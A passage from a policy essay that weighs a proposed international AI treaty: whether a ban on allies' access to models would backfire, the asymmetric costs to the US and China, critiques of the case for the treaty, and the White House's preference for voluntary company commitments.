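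A ban could also push an ally to train its own models. If the ally could use American models only over the internet, it would have to trust Washington not to cut it off in a trade dispute, and it might decide not to take that risk. A clause meant to prevent evasion of the cap would then have created another competitor outside it. Defenders can reply that the ally would still need chips, which come from a few suppliers that a treaty could control. This reply is fairly strong as long as there are so few suppliers, but it implies that the useful part of the ban is the control on chips.

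The same ban would also require the United States to give up more than China, because American companies have far more AI infrastructure in allied countries than Chinese companies do. China would lose some of the computing it rents abroad, but the United States is already trying to cut off that access without a treaty.

Others doubt the case for any such treaty. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book gives much less support for its claims that a treaty is the best remedy and that countries must adopt one now. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own plan has major drawbacks, including the loss of America's technological lead, the risk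 that inspections leak secrets, and new opportunities for authoritarian governments. They accept these drawbacks because they think the danger of racing ahead is greater. A government that put that danger at a tenth of their estimate could reasonably reject the plan.

For now the White House has preferred promises from companies. In October 2026 Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).
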